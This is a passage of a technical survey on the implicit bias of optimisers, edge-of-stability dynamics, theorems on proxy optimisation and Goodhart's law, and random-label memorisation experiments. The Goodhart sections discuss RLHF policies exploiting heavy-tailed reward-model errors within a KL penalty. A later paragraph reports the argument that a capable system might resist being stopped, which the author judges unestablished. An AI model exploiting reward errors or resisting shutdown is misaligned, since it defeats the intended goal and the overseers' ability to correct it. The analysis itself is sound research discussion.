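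What does not wash out is the way the optimiser measures the length of a step. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, study a family of methods, called steepest descent, that differ only in this measure. On separable data each one maximises the margin relative to its own measure of length. For the example x = (1, 2) with the answer +1:

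- Gradient descent uses ordinary length and goes in the direction (1, 2).
- Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest slope and goes in the direction (0, 1).
- Sign descent changes every weight by the same amount and goes in the direction (1, 1).

All three drive the same loss to zero on the same data. For the new input (3, −1), the first and third give +1 and the second gives −1.

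Modern optimisers differ from gradient descent in similar ways. Muon, which adjusts whole weight matrices, evens out the strength of each update across directions. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) credits Fan and colleagues with proving that an exact version of Muon maximises a margin based on the spectral norm, the most that a matrix can stretch any vector. The evidence is mixed on Adam, a widely used optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Soudry and colleagues ran Adam for two million passes over a small dataset and it did not reach the maximum-margin separator, whereas *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) cites a proof that Adam tends towards the ordinary maximum margin. These results need not conflict, because Adam's divisor usually includes a small constant. Once the gradients are much smaller than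 this constant, Adam's steps are proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent, but reaching that point can take longer than anyone trains.

The network's architecture also affects which separator gradient descent reaches, even when the network computes only linear functions. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys results for linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together. Fully connected linear networks still reach the ordinary maximum-margin separator if the loss goes to zero. Networks with diagonal matrices can represent exactly the same functions, but training them favours separators that use few inputs.

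The main theorems for nonlinear networks cover homogeneous ones, in which multiplying all the weights by α multiplies the output by α^L for some fixed L. A three-layer network with ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero), no bias terms and no skip connections has L = 3, so doubling its weights multiplies its output by eight. Once the network gets every training example right, scaling up all its weights always lowers the loss, as in the linear case. Vardi reports that Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, proved that if the loss of a homogeneous network becomes small enough under continuous gradient descent, the loss goes to zero and the weights converge in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin.

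This is weaker than the linear theorem, because a point can satisfy those conditions without even being a local maximum of the margin. Vardi also noted that researchers did not yet understand the bias of networks with skip connections, which most large models use. Experiments show some of the predicted behaviour. According to Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, Lyu and Li observed that margins kept growing relative to the size of the weights in small image-recognition networks.

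These theorems also describe the limit of infinite training time. Vardi describes a result for certain diagonal networks in which the solution still depends heavily on the scale of the initial weights when training stops at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰, which most practitioners would call zero. A large margin on the training set also does not by itself guarantee a low error rate on new cases.

### Confidence after the last training error

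A classifier's probabilities depend on the length of its weight vector, which keeps growing after the classifier gets every training example right, so the probabilities keep moving towards 0 and 1. This slightly lowers the cross-entropy on new cases it classifies correctly, but the loss on cases it gets wrong grows without limit, because ln(1 + e^(−m)) is close to −m when the margin m is large and negative.

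Suppose the maximum-margin separator ŵ classifies 99 of 100 test cases correctly and gives the last one a margin of −1. At step 10,000, that case has a margin of about −9.2 and adds 0.092 to the average test loss. At step 100 million, it adds 0.184, though accuracy is still 99%.

Soudry and colleagues found this pattern in a convolutional network trained with SGD on CIFAR-10:

| Passes over the data | Length of weight vector | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
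|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

They conclude that the rising validation loss does not mean the model is getting worse, and they advise practitioners to watch the validation error instead. That is right for someone who uses only the model's top answer, but the model is getting worse for anyone who acts on its probabilities. If the 8.9% of answers that are wrong account for nearly all of the final loss, each has an average loss of about 13, which corresponds to a probability of roughly two in a million for the correct class.

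Wu and colleagues, whose theorem on early stopping appeared earlier, also studied the average squared difference between a model's probabilities and the true ones. This difference, called calibration error (unrelated to calibrated surrogates), goes to zero as the sample grows if descent stops at the best time, but stays above a fixed level if descent runs to convergence. Accuracy can also suffer when labels are noisy. For a broad class of such problems, stopped descent gets close to the lowest possible error rate with a number of examples that grows polynomially with the accuracy required, whereas any classifier that fits every training label needs exponentially many. Watching the validation error would catch the poorer accuracy, but not the overconfidence.

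### What weight decay and early stopping change

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding (λ/2) times the squared length of the weight vector to the loss, a penalty that restores a finite minimum. In the one-weight case with λ = 0.01, the minimum is at w = 3.36, where the probability is 0.966. With λ = 0.0001, the minimum is at w = 7.23, where the probability is 0.9993.

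The penalty also changes the direction. Soudry and colleagues cite a result by Rosset and colleagues that the minimiser's direction approaches that of the maximum-margin separator as λ shrinks to zero. When λ is fixed above zero, the minimiser's direction generally differs from that of the maximum-margin separator, because examples farther from the boundary still influence it somewhat.

Early stopping has a similar effect without a penalty. Stopping the one-weight example at time 100 leaves the weight at 4.57, about 1.4 times the minimiser for λ = 0.01. Wu and colleagues prove that, for smooth convex losses, each stopping time has a matching λ for which the ratio of the early-stopped and penalised weight vectors' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between the vectors is at most 45 degrees. These bounds are loose, and for logistic regression with more weights than examples,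 the distance between the two solutions can grow without bound in the worst case. Neither method determines the right level of confidence, so practitioners must still choose λ or the stopping time.

### The edge of stability

The original maximum-margin theorem requires a small learning rate. Neural networks often train with rates too large for such theorems to apply, and the curvature of the loss, rather than the margin, then drifts towards an extreme.

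On the one-dimensional loss ½Sx², where S is the curvature, a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. With η = 0.1 and S = 19, the factor is −0.9, so x changes sign at each step and gets closer to 0. With S = 21, the factor is −1.1, so x still changes sign but gets 10% further from 0 each time. The boundary is S = 2/η. In a network with many weights, the relevant curvature is the sharpness, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most.

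In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks on all the examples at once and measured the sharpness during training. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η and then hovered there, although one would expect it to stay below that threshold in successful training. Meanwhile, the loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. In one run with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 and the weights began to oscillate. The loss spiked about 215 steps later and then resumed falling. When the researchers cut the learning rate in another run, raising the threshold from 200 to 300, the sharpness immediately began rising again.

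The learning rate therefore limits curvature, even though the loss contains no such limit. Without this limit, curvature can rise much higher, as it did from 6.3 to 2,227.6 in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with nearly continuous descent. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that lower curvature improves performance on new cases. Learning rates small enough to keep curvature below the threshold also work, but training is slower. One network needed 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

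Other optimisers have their own thresholds. *The Road Taken* (2026) writes them in the common form ηSΓ ≤ 2, where S is a suitably scaled sharpness and Γ reflects momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. For the standard version of momentum, set to 0.9, the limit on sharpness rises from 2/η to 3.8/η. With small random batches, the sharpness does not settle at a fixed value, though the learning rate and batch size still strongly influence it.

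### Why the oscillation does not grow without limit

A two-variable loss, simplified from an example by Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, shows the mechanism. Let the loss be ½yx² − 0.01y. It has the shape of a valley, with x as the position across it and y as the position along it. The curvature across the valley is also y, so the valley narrows as y grows. Each step of gradient descent makes two changes:

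- x is multiplied by 1 − ηy
- y changes by η × (0.01 − x²/2)

With η = 0.3, the threshold is y = 6.67. While x is close to zero, y rises by 0.003 per step and the valley steepens. At y = 7 the multiplier for x is −1.1, so x jumps back and forth across the valley, landing farther from zero each time. Once x is more than about 0.14 from zero, x²/2 exceeds 0.01 and y starts to fall. When y drops below 6.67, the jumps shrink and the cycle repeats. The oscillation lowers the curvature that caused it. A quadratic approximation of the loss cannot show this effect because its curvature is constant.

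Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, average out the oscillation. The smoothed path, which they call the central flow, follows continuous descent but cannot enter regions with sharpness above 2/η. The loss along this path falls steadily, even when the measured loss does not. They derived the equations informally, but the predictions closely match long training runs of several practical networks, though less closely for cross-entropy. Their theory covers only training that uses all the examples at every step.

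Two papers from late 2026 give this stronger support. Berthier considers valleys whose floor is much flatter than their walls, with a small ratio ε between the two, and derives the central flow as the limit when ε goes to zero. The motion has three timescales. With ε = 0.0001, x changes sign at every step, the oscillation grows and shrinks over about a hundred steps, and the weights drift along the valley over about ten thousand. Berthier calls the results conjectures with strong supporting evidence, since the method does not prove convergence.

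Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, then connected this model to a rival. Rod flow follows the midpoint between two successive positions and the distance between them, so it averages out only the alternation in sign. The central flow averages out the swelling and shrinking too. Both follow from one formula for a pair of positions w and w′:

L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

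The gradient of this expression is zero only when gradient descent has stopped, with w = w′, or when it alternates forever between the two positions. Regis and Chewi extended both models to momentum and Adam, and in their experiments both models tracked real training runs through the transition to the edge.

### Why the sharpness reaches the threshold

These models explain why training stays at the edge better than they explain why it gets there. The formula for pairs of positions comes from Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, who also used it to prove an identity. Take the curvature along each step, and average it over the run with weights equal to the squared lengths of the steps. Then

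average curvature = 2/η − 2 × (total fall in loss) / (total squared movement)

The loss has a lower bound, so if the total squared movement of the weights grows without limit, the last term shrinks toward zero and the average approaches 2/η. With η = 0.01 and a total fall in loss of 2, the average is 196 when the total squared movement is 1, and zero when it is 0.02.

Litman calls the threshold "a global attractor", which is too strong, because the result depends on the sum of the squared steps growing without bound. In the one-weight logistic example, the steps shrink as 1/t, so their squares add up to a finite number. The curvature, about e^(−w), falls towards zero as the weight grows. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues also found that sharpness usually dropped at the end of training in networks trained on cross-entropy, as the margins became large.

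No general theorem explains the initial rise in sharpness. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that sharpness rises only when it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective learning rate lets it increase. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves the rise for one very small network with particular starting weights. In that case, the margins move towards zero, where the logistic loss curves most.

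### Large steps on separable data

Wu and Braverman (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that on separable data gradient descent eventually minimises the logistic loss with any constant learning rate, however large. Training may oscillate at first, but they showed that the weights then grow steadily and diverge along the maximum-margin direction. The guarantee does not extend to the exponential loss e^(−m), although the two losses are nearly equal when the margin m is large. The slope of the exponential loss grows exponentially on wrong answers, so one overshoot can cause a larger one, whereas the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

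Crawshaw and Liu showed that with two-dimensional inputs, the duration of the oscillation stays bounded however large the learning rate η is, and they conjectured the same for any dimension. *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (Wen, Wen and Teng, 2026) disproved the conjecture. For n examples in d dimensions, with n fixed and a small enough margin, the longest possible duration grows as (ln η)^k, where k is the smaller of n − 2 and d − 2. With three examples in three dimensions, squaring the learning rate roughly doubles the longest possible duration. In their construction, two examples alternately dominate the updates, and the loss can keep oscillating after the classifier gets every example right.

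## Mathematical models of optimising an incomplete objective

Gradient descent can push a model's weights to extremes that its loss never specifies. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) makes a related claim about the results of optimisation, that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result can be very bad. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

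Optimisation changes a variable that the objective ignores only when doing so improves something the objective does measure. If the variable affects nothing measured, its gradient is zero and it stays where it was. Whether it is pushed to an extreme therefore depends on how the measured and ignored variables are connected. Several mathematical models specify this connection. In these models, which maximise a value instead of minimising a loss, a proxy is a measurable stand-in for that value.

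### Objectives with an ordinary target

Some objectives ask for an ordinary value, not the highest possible one. A heating system can keep a room at 20 degrees without doing anything unusual. But temperatures fluctuate, so the expected squared loss has two parts:

expected loss = (average temperature − 20)² + variance

If the average is 20 and the standard deviation is 1 degree, the expected loss is 1, all of it from variance. Sealing the windows and locking the door might cut the standard deviation to 0.1 and the loss to 0.01. The temperature is still ordinary, but its variance is extremely low and the room gets very little fresh air. A tolerance band, with no loss between 19 and 21 degrees, weakens the pressure to reduce variance but does not remove it if the temperature could still leave the band.

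An ordinary target limits what extreme measures can gain, in this case to at most 1, so a modest penalty for disruption would outweigh the gain. If the objective can rise without limit, the gain can exceed any fixed penalty.

### A budget shared by measured and ignored features

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world as a list of features with these properties:

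- People value every feature, so the true value rises with each one.
- Every feature uses up a shared budget, so the total cost also rises with each one.
- Each feature has a lower bound.
- The proxy rises with the features it includes and ignores at least one.

If optimisation converges to the feasible state with the highest proxy value, every ignored feature ends at its lower bound. To prove this, suppose an ignored feature is still above its bound. Lowering it slightly frees some resources without changing the proxy, and using them to increase a measured feature raises the proxy. The original state therefore did not have the highest proxy value.

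Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two features, x for happiness and y for beauty. The true value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither feature can fall below 0, and the budget requires 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20. From a start at (3, 3), one possible path first spends the unused budget on x and then pays for more x by giving up y:

| Stage | x (proxy) | y | True value |
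|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Budget used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Proxy optimum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every stage, while the true value rises and then falls. Giving up the last unit of y adds only 0.08 to x, but the proxy gives no reason to keep that unit. The best feasible state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a true value of 6.64.

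Starting at (2, 2), which is worth 4, leads to the same proxy optimum, but reaching it is now an improvement of 0.25. The theorem determines the final values of the ignored features, but whether the result is worse than the starting point depends on where optimisation starts.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a recommender system as an illustration. Its four features are ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of all four, but the proxy includes only the first two. The sum of the four features' squares can be at most 100. In their simulation, the true value rises, levels off and then drops quickly as the system optimises the proxy. If no feature can fall below zero, the proxy is highest when the two measured features are each 7.07 and the other two are zero, which gives a true value of 14.1. This is worse than the starting value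 of 18 for a system with measured features at 3 and ignored ones at 6, but better than the starting value of 12 for a system with all four at 3.

### Compactness and its critics

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which optimising a proxy can do unlimited harm. The condition is that, for every level of true value u, the set of states that are within budget and worth at least u is compact when the lower bounds are ignored. A compact set includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity, so moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either over budget or worth less than u.

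Neth's example meets the condition. The budget keeps both features below 4.32, so in a state worth at least u, neither feature can be lower than u − 4.32. By contrast, the set of states worth at least u is not compact if the budget is x + y ≤ 5, the true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Lowering x by 1 then allows y to rise by 1, which raises the true value by 1. This trade can be repeated forever, so the proxy and the true value rise together without limit.

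By the theorem, compactness holds if and only if the following is true for every incomplete proxy and every feature it ignores. Whatever level of true value is chosen, a low enough lower bound on the ignored feature makes full optimisation of the proxy end at or below that level. In Neth's first example, the final value is 4.25 when the lower bound on y is 0, 3.29 when it is −1, and −5.68 when it is −10. The last two are worse than the value at the starting point, (2, 2).

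Neth objects that compactness is too weak because it describes what would happen if the bounds were low, and they may not be. With a bound of 0 and a start at (2, 2), compactness holds and optimising the proxy still increases true value. Neth also finds the condition too strong, since it excludes every true value function with a limit on how low it can go. If a squashing function maps x + y to a number between 0 and 1, every state keeps its rank and optimising the proxy still leads to the same poor corner, but compactness fails.

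The second objection does not touch the theorem, since harm cannot be unlimited when value has a floor. It does show that compactness is the wrong test for ordinary, limited harm. Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every affordable state with the highest true value, at least one ignored feature is above its lower bound.
- Actual Balance: some ignored feature is above its lower bound at the start, and every affordable state with that feature at its bound is worse than the start.

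Full optimisation puts every ignored feature at its bound. Minimal Balance therefore implies that the proxy optimum is not the best state, and Actual Balance implies that it is worse than the starting state. Neth's example satisfies Minimal Balance from either starting point. It does not satisfy Actual Balance from (2, 2), but it does from (3, 3), because no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25.

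These conditions fit the problem better and need a less precise idea of value. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, and Minimal Balance requires only that some states be best. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it stipulates that every state of the kind the optimiser will reach is worse than the present one. We therefore need to know the particular case to judge whether the condition is plausible. A university department that judges research by the number of papers probably satisfies it, because no number of worthless papers makes up for having no significant ones.

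Both results also describe only the end state of optimisation, not how quickly it is reached. They assume that the optimiser can trade every ignored feature for a measured one, which is often false. For example, a heating system cannot warm a room by lowering the quality of the plumbing.

### Proxies that are wrong in only a few places

A proxy can also take account of everything and still be slightly wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study how bad the consequences could be. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it ever more strongly always drives the human value to its minimum. In one example, a system controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach:

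| Outcome | Human value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three outcomes in four, but a strong optimiser chooses the one it gets wrong. Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no state as perfect (a value of 1), a catastrophic proxy exists whenever the permitted error rate allows even one wrong state. Twenty on/off switches have about a million settings, so even 99.9999% accuracy allows one wrong state. If people rate some states as perfect and use at least three different ratings, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about all the perfect states and one more.

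When states vary continuously, some catastrophic proxy will pass the accuracy test, however strict the test is. The proof constructs one by adding a spike to the human value function at the worst state, too narrow for the test to detect.

These theorems concern the worst proxy that could pass a test. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems do not establish how likely training is to produce such a proxy, and they describe the spiked proxy as "not particularly natural". Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training produces, which their model does not include.

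Suppose a world has 10,000 states, none worth more than 0.9, and the proxy gives 100 of them, picked at random, a random score between 0 and 1. The chance that at least one of these scores exceeds 0.9 is 99.997%, so a strong optimiser will almost certainly choose a state that the proxy has scored wrongly. Because the errors fell at random, the chosen state is on average as good as a randomly drawn one. That could still be terrible for people whose present situation is much better than a random state. This failure differs from the railway crash, which requires the error to fall on the worst outcome.

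Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that include every feature but weigh them differently from people. They prove that optimising such a proxy can reduce the true value to a given level or below exactly when some Pareto-optimal state has a value at or below that level. A state is Pareto-optimal if no feature can improve without another getting worse. In Neth's example, the corner (4.25, 0) is such a state. Optimising the proxy 2x + y leads to a true value of 6.47, only slightly below the best possible 6.64. Reaching the corner requires a proxy that weighs x at least 19 times as heavily as y. The theorem establishes that such a proxy exists, but a developer who has identified all the features may choose weights much closer to 2x + y.

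### Goodhart's law and the tails of the error

The best-known general statement about proxies is Goodhart's law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart originally remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) find similar patterns in neuroscience, economics and ecology, and note that proxies often fail only partially.

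*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats the proxy score as the true value plus an error, and models stronger optimisation as keeping only the items with the highest scores. The outcome then depends on how quickly large errors become rare (the tail of the error).

Suppose half of all answers are good (worth 1), half are bad (worth 0), and the error is independent of quality. The table gives the share of good answers among those that score above a threshold, for three kinds of error. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1. The exponential error exceeds t with probability e^(−t), and the power-law error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for t of at least 1.

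| Threshold | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.759 | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.731 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 0.944 | 0.731 | 0.771 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.731 | 0.578 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.731 | 0.508 |

To pass a threshold of t, a good answer needs an error of at least t − 1 and a bad one needs an error of at least t. With normal errors, the larger error becomes ever rarer relative to the smaller one as t rises, so a high threshold selects good answers. With exponential errors, the smaller error is always e times as likely as the larger one, so raising the threshold doesn't make a passing answer more likely to be good. With power-law errors, an error of 100 is almost as common as one of 99, so an answer that passes a very high threshold does so because of luck.

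El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "weak Goodhart" for cases where optimising a proxy further is useless, and "strong Goodhart" for cases where it is harmful. As a rough guide for thick-tailed errors, they suggest that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 with the goal can safely be used to pick the top 14% of candidates, but not a smaller share.

"Harmful" here means that further selection loses earlier gains. The power-law column falls from its peak of 0.889 but never below 0.5, the share before any selection. Whenever the error is independent of the true value, a better item is at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one. This kind of selection can therefore lose everything it gained, but it cannot make the expected result worse than no selection.

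*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies these ideas to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to score highly on a reward model learned from people's judgements. Developers usually add a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. They hope that keeping the model close to the original will prevent it from exploiting errors in the reward.

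This protection can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the original model produces outputs with a reward above t with probability 1/t³. Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds more than 10 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to one in 100,000 adds just as much, at a divergence of only 0.0003. The average reward can therefore grow without limit while the divergence shrinks to zero. A light-tailed true value stays near the original model's level, because a tiny divergence can change it only slightly. Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist, but they don't prove that training finds them. They also show that weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit if the true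 value has no ceiling and the error is light-tailed and independent of it.

They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found rewards that looked mostly light-tailed. An adversarial search for high-scoring text found no string that would raise the average reward much relative to the divergence required. Producing the best string 1% of the time would add about 0.02 to the average reward, at a divergence of 13.35. These results are only indirect evidence about the error in the reward, and no search could cover more than a tiny fraction of possible texts.

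### When the error depends on the true value

The light-tailed results are puzzling because other researchers had found that quality fell when they optimised reward models hard. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. They give an example in which the true value has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a variance of 4 for answers with a true value between −1 and 1, and zero for all other answers. All the tails are light and the error averages zero at every level of quality, but very high scores come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive errors. They state that the expected true value tends to 0 as the score threshold rises. The limit is actually 1, because the better middling answers need smaller errors to reach the threshold. The example still supports their point, since the expected true value approaches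 1 instead of growing without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and study two cases. In the first, the goal and the error are jointly normal. The expected goal is then proportional to the proxy score, so a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal never becomes harmful, however strong the optimisation. The correlation between proxy and goal among the top scores fades to zero, but the goal keeps rising, which they call benign Goodhart.

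In the second case, the error has a power-law tail and tends to be large when the goal is small. Selecting high scores lowers the average value of the goal from 1 towards its minimum of zero. Surprisingly, a thinner tail makes the decline faster. With a tail that shrinks as 1/t³, the expected goal at a threshold of 10 is roughly 0.01; with 1/t⁵, roughly 0.0001. These figures take the smallest possible error as 1 and use the formula for large thresholds. One therefore cannot predict how much harm optimisation does from tail thickness alone.

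The budget model gives a concrete reason for such dependence. When increasing the measured features requires reducing the ignored ones, states reach the highest proxy scores because their ignored features are low.

### Extreme outcomes from moderate weights

One objection to Russell's claim is that deep learning does not behave as he describes. Most of a network's weights stay moderate during training, and under a standard way of setting the initial weights, the average change in a weight approaches zero as the network gets wider. Weights do keep growing on separable data, but only logarithmically.

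This is a good reply to a claim about weights, but Russell's claim can be read as one about outcomes, and moderate weights can produce extreme outcomes. The zero forecast for slow-selling goods comes from a single weight of zero, which is not an extreme value, but a shop that relies on that forecast has the lowest stock possible. Small changes in many weights can also add up. If a model multiplies each of a million weights by an input of +1 or −1, adds the results and divides the total by 1,000, then changing every weight by 0.001 in the right direction moves the output by 1.

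A related but stronger objection is that training a model hard on a measure does not make the model pursue that measure by every available means. Language models are trained to predict text, but a model with a low prediction loss does not act to make the world's text more predictable. The text is fixed during this training and only the predictions vary, so the optimiser cannot sacrifice features of the world to lower the loss.

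The theorems therefore apply only to features that the optimisation can change. For a model that trains on fixed text, these features are properties of its outputs. For a recommender system that learns from its users' reactions, they can include the users' habits. The objection does not invalidate the mathematics, but anyone who applies the theorems must show that the optimiser can change the ignored feature and that this feature competes with something the loss measures.

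### The case for a limit on optimisation

Maier and colleagues use the results on tails to argue for a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They reason that nobody can write down the intended goal, so nobody can know the tails of the error. The error can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves unconstrained, so its tails are unlikely to be thinner than the goal's. They therefore call strong Goodhart a "plausible default" and conclude that developers should stop early or restrict what the model can represent, because nobody can locate the turning point in advance.

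The number of dimensions does not determine whether the total error has heavy tails. A sum of independent errors has light tails if each error has a fixed maximum size, however many errors there are, while a single heavy-tailed error can make the whole sum heavy-tailed. Not knowing how heavy the tails are is also not evidence that they are heavy.

The results on tails also apply poorly to loss functions. Maier and colleagues turn a loss into a quantity to maximise by taking e^(−loss). If the loss is never negative, this quantity lies between 0 and 1, so the proxy cannot grow without limit as it does in most of the theorems. Using minus the loss does not help, because it cannot exceed zero. The result of optimisation then depends on how good the models with nearly minimal loss are, which the thickness of a tail does not determine. The theorems are more relevant to learned reward models, whose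 scores often have no upper limit.

The budget model gives a better argument for their concern and needs no assumption about tails. If a proxy omits something people value, and the system can trade it away, full optimisation will trade it away. Even in this model, a limit on optimisation is hard to set. In Neth's example, on a path that uses up the spare budget first, the true value peaks at x = 3.58 from a start at (3, 3) and at x = 4 from a start at (2, 2). A limit that suits the first start gives up a fifth of the possible gain from the second. Anyone who sets a limit without knowing where the peak is cannot tell whether the limit falls before it.

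Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the optimisation rather than only shortening it. If the system holds every ignored feature constant, starting at (3, 3) leads to 6.58 and the decline never begins. They also prove that, under further conditions, people can reach the best state by repeatedly updating the proxy. At each step, the proxy includes the features with the highest and lowest value per unit of cost, while the others stay fixed. Neth replies that this requires measuring every feature and its effect on the true value, and that people use proxies because they cannot do so.

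Neth suggests optimising the proxy until the true value starts to fall, then stopping to look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse, so nobody has to locate the turning point in advance. It can fail if the harm appears late, has several possible causes, or affects something nobody is watching. Maier and colleagues would add that a capable system might resist being stopped, so the first mistake could be irreversible. That would be a strong reason to stop early, but the theorems on proxies do not establish that capable systems behave this way.

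## Experiments on networks that fit their training data and still generalise poorly

A proxy can fail because it omits something people value. A loss can also be right about every training example and still not determine how a model behaves on new cases, because a large network can usually fit those examples perfectly with many different weight settings. Some of these settings are nearly useless on new cases. Ordinary training seldom produces such poor settings, so experimenters have had to create them deliberately, and the methods that work give clues about what good generalisation depends on.

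### Random labels

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the label of each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 with one chosen at random from the dataset's ten classes. The new labels had no relation to the images, so nothing learned from them could apply to new images. Standard networks still fitted the random labels, with the same training settings as for the true ones.

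| Network | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

After training on random labels, the networks did no better than guessing on test images. Training took only a small constant factor longer than it did with the true labels. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

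Memorising takes fewer weights than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples that have d input numbers each. The construction works like this:

- The first d weights turn each input into a single number z, chosen so that no two examples share a value.
- The network has n units of the form max(0, z − b), and each threshold b lies just below one example's z.
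- In order of increasing z, the first example activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on. Each output weight can therefore correct the answer for one more example without disturbing the earlier ones.

If the values of z are 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the targets are +1, −1 and +1, the output weights are 2, −8 and 16. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image, about 103,000 weights are enough, and the Inception network had 1.6 million.

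The experiment rules out a common kind of explanation for good performance on true labels, in which a bound on the gap between training and test error depends only on the network family. Such a bound must also hold for random labels, where the gap is 90 percentage points. It therefore cannot be lower than 90 points for true labels, even though the same Inception network has a gap of only about 14 points there. Low training loss cannot explain the good performance either, since the network reached it with both sets of labels.

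Zhang and colleagues also tested whether explicit regularisation, such as weight decay or random cropping of the images, explained why networks generalise. Using both techniques raised Inception's score on the true labels only modestly, from 85.8% to 89.1%. On ImageNet, a network with regularisation still fitted about 90% of the random labels. The researchers conclude that regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit the random labels.

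Since then, a popular explanation has been that training favours the simplest of the models that fit, where "simple" might mean short weight vectors, smooth functions or short descriptions. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object that they know of no theorem linking generalisation to the simplicity of a single model, which depends on the language used to describe it. Classical theorems link generalisation to the simplicity of a whole family of models, where a simple family is one that can fit few sets of labels. The family sin(αx) looks simple because it has only one parameter, but it isn't simple in this sense, since it can fit any labels on suitably chosen sets of points of any size.

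Some bounds for individual large networks give informative numbers. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that these bounds are tight only when compressible models fit the data, which is an assumption about the learning problem. That seems right, but the assumption may well be true of natural images. If so, the data partly explain good generalisation, and this explanation may not apply to other kinds of data.

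Networks trained on random labels still learn something about the images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the first layer's weights line up, on average, with the directions in which the images vary. They also trained networks on 20,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and then on 25,000 different images with true labels. Depending on the settings, the earlier training made the later training faster or slower. In both of their illustrative cases, it lowered the final test accuracy on true labels.

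### Leading SGD to a bad minimum

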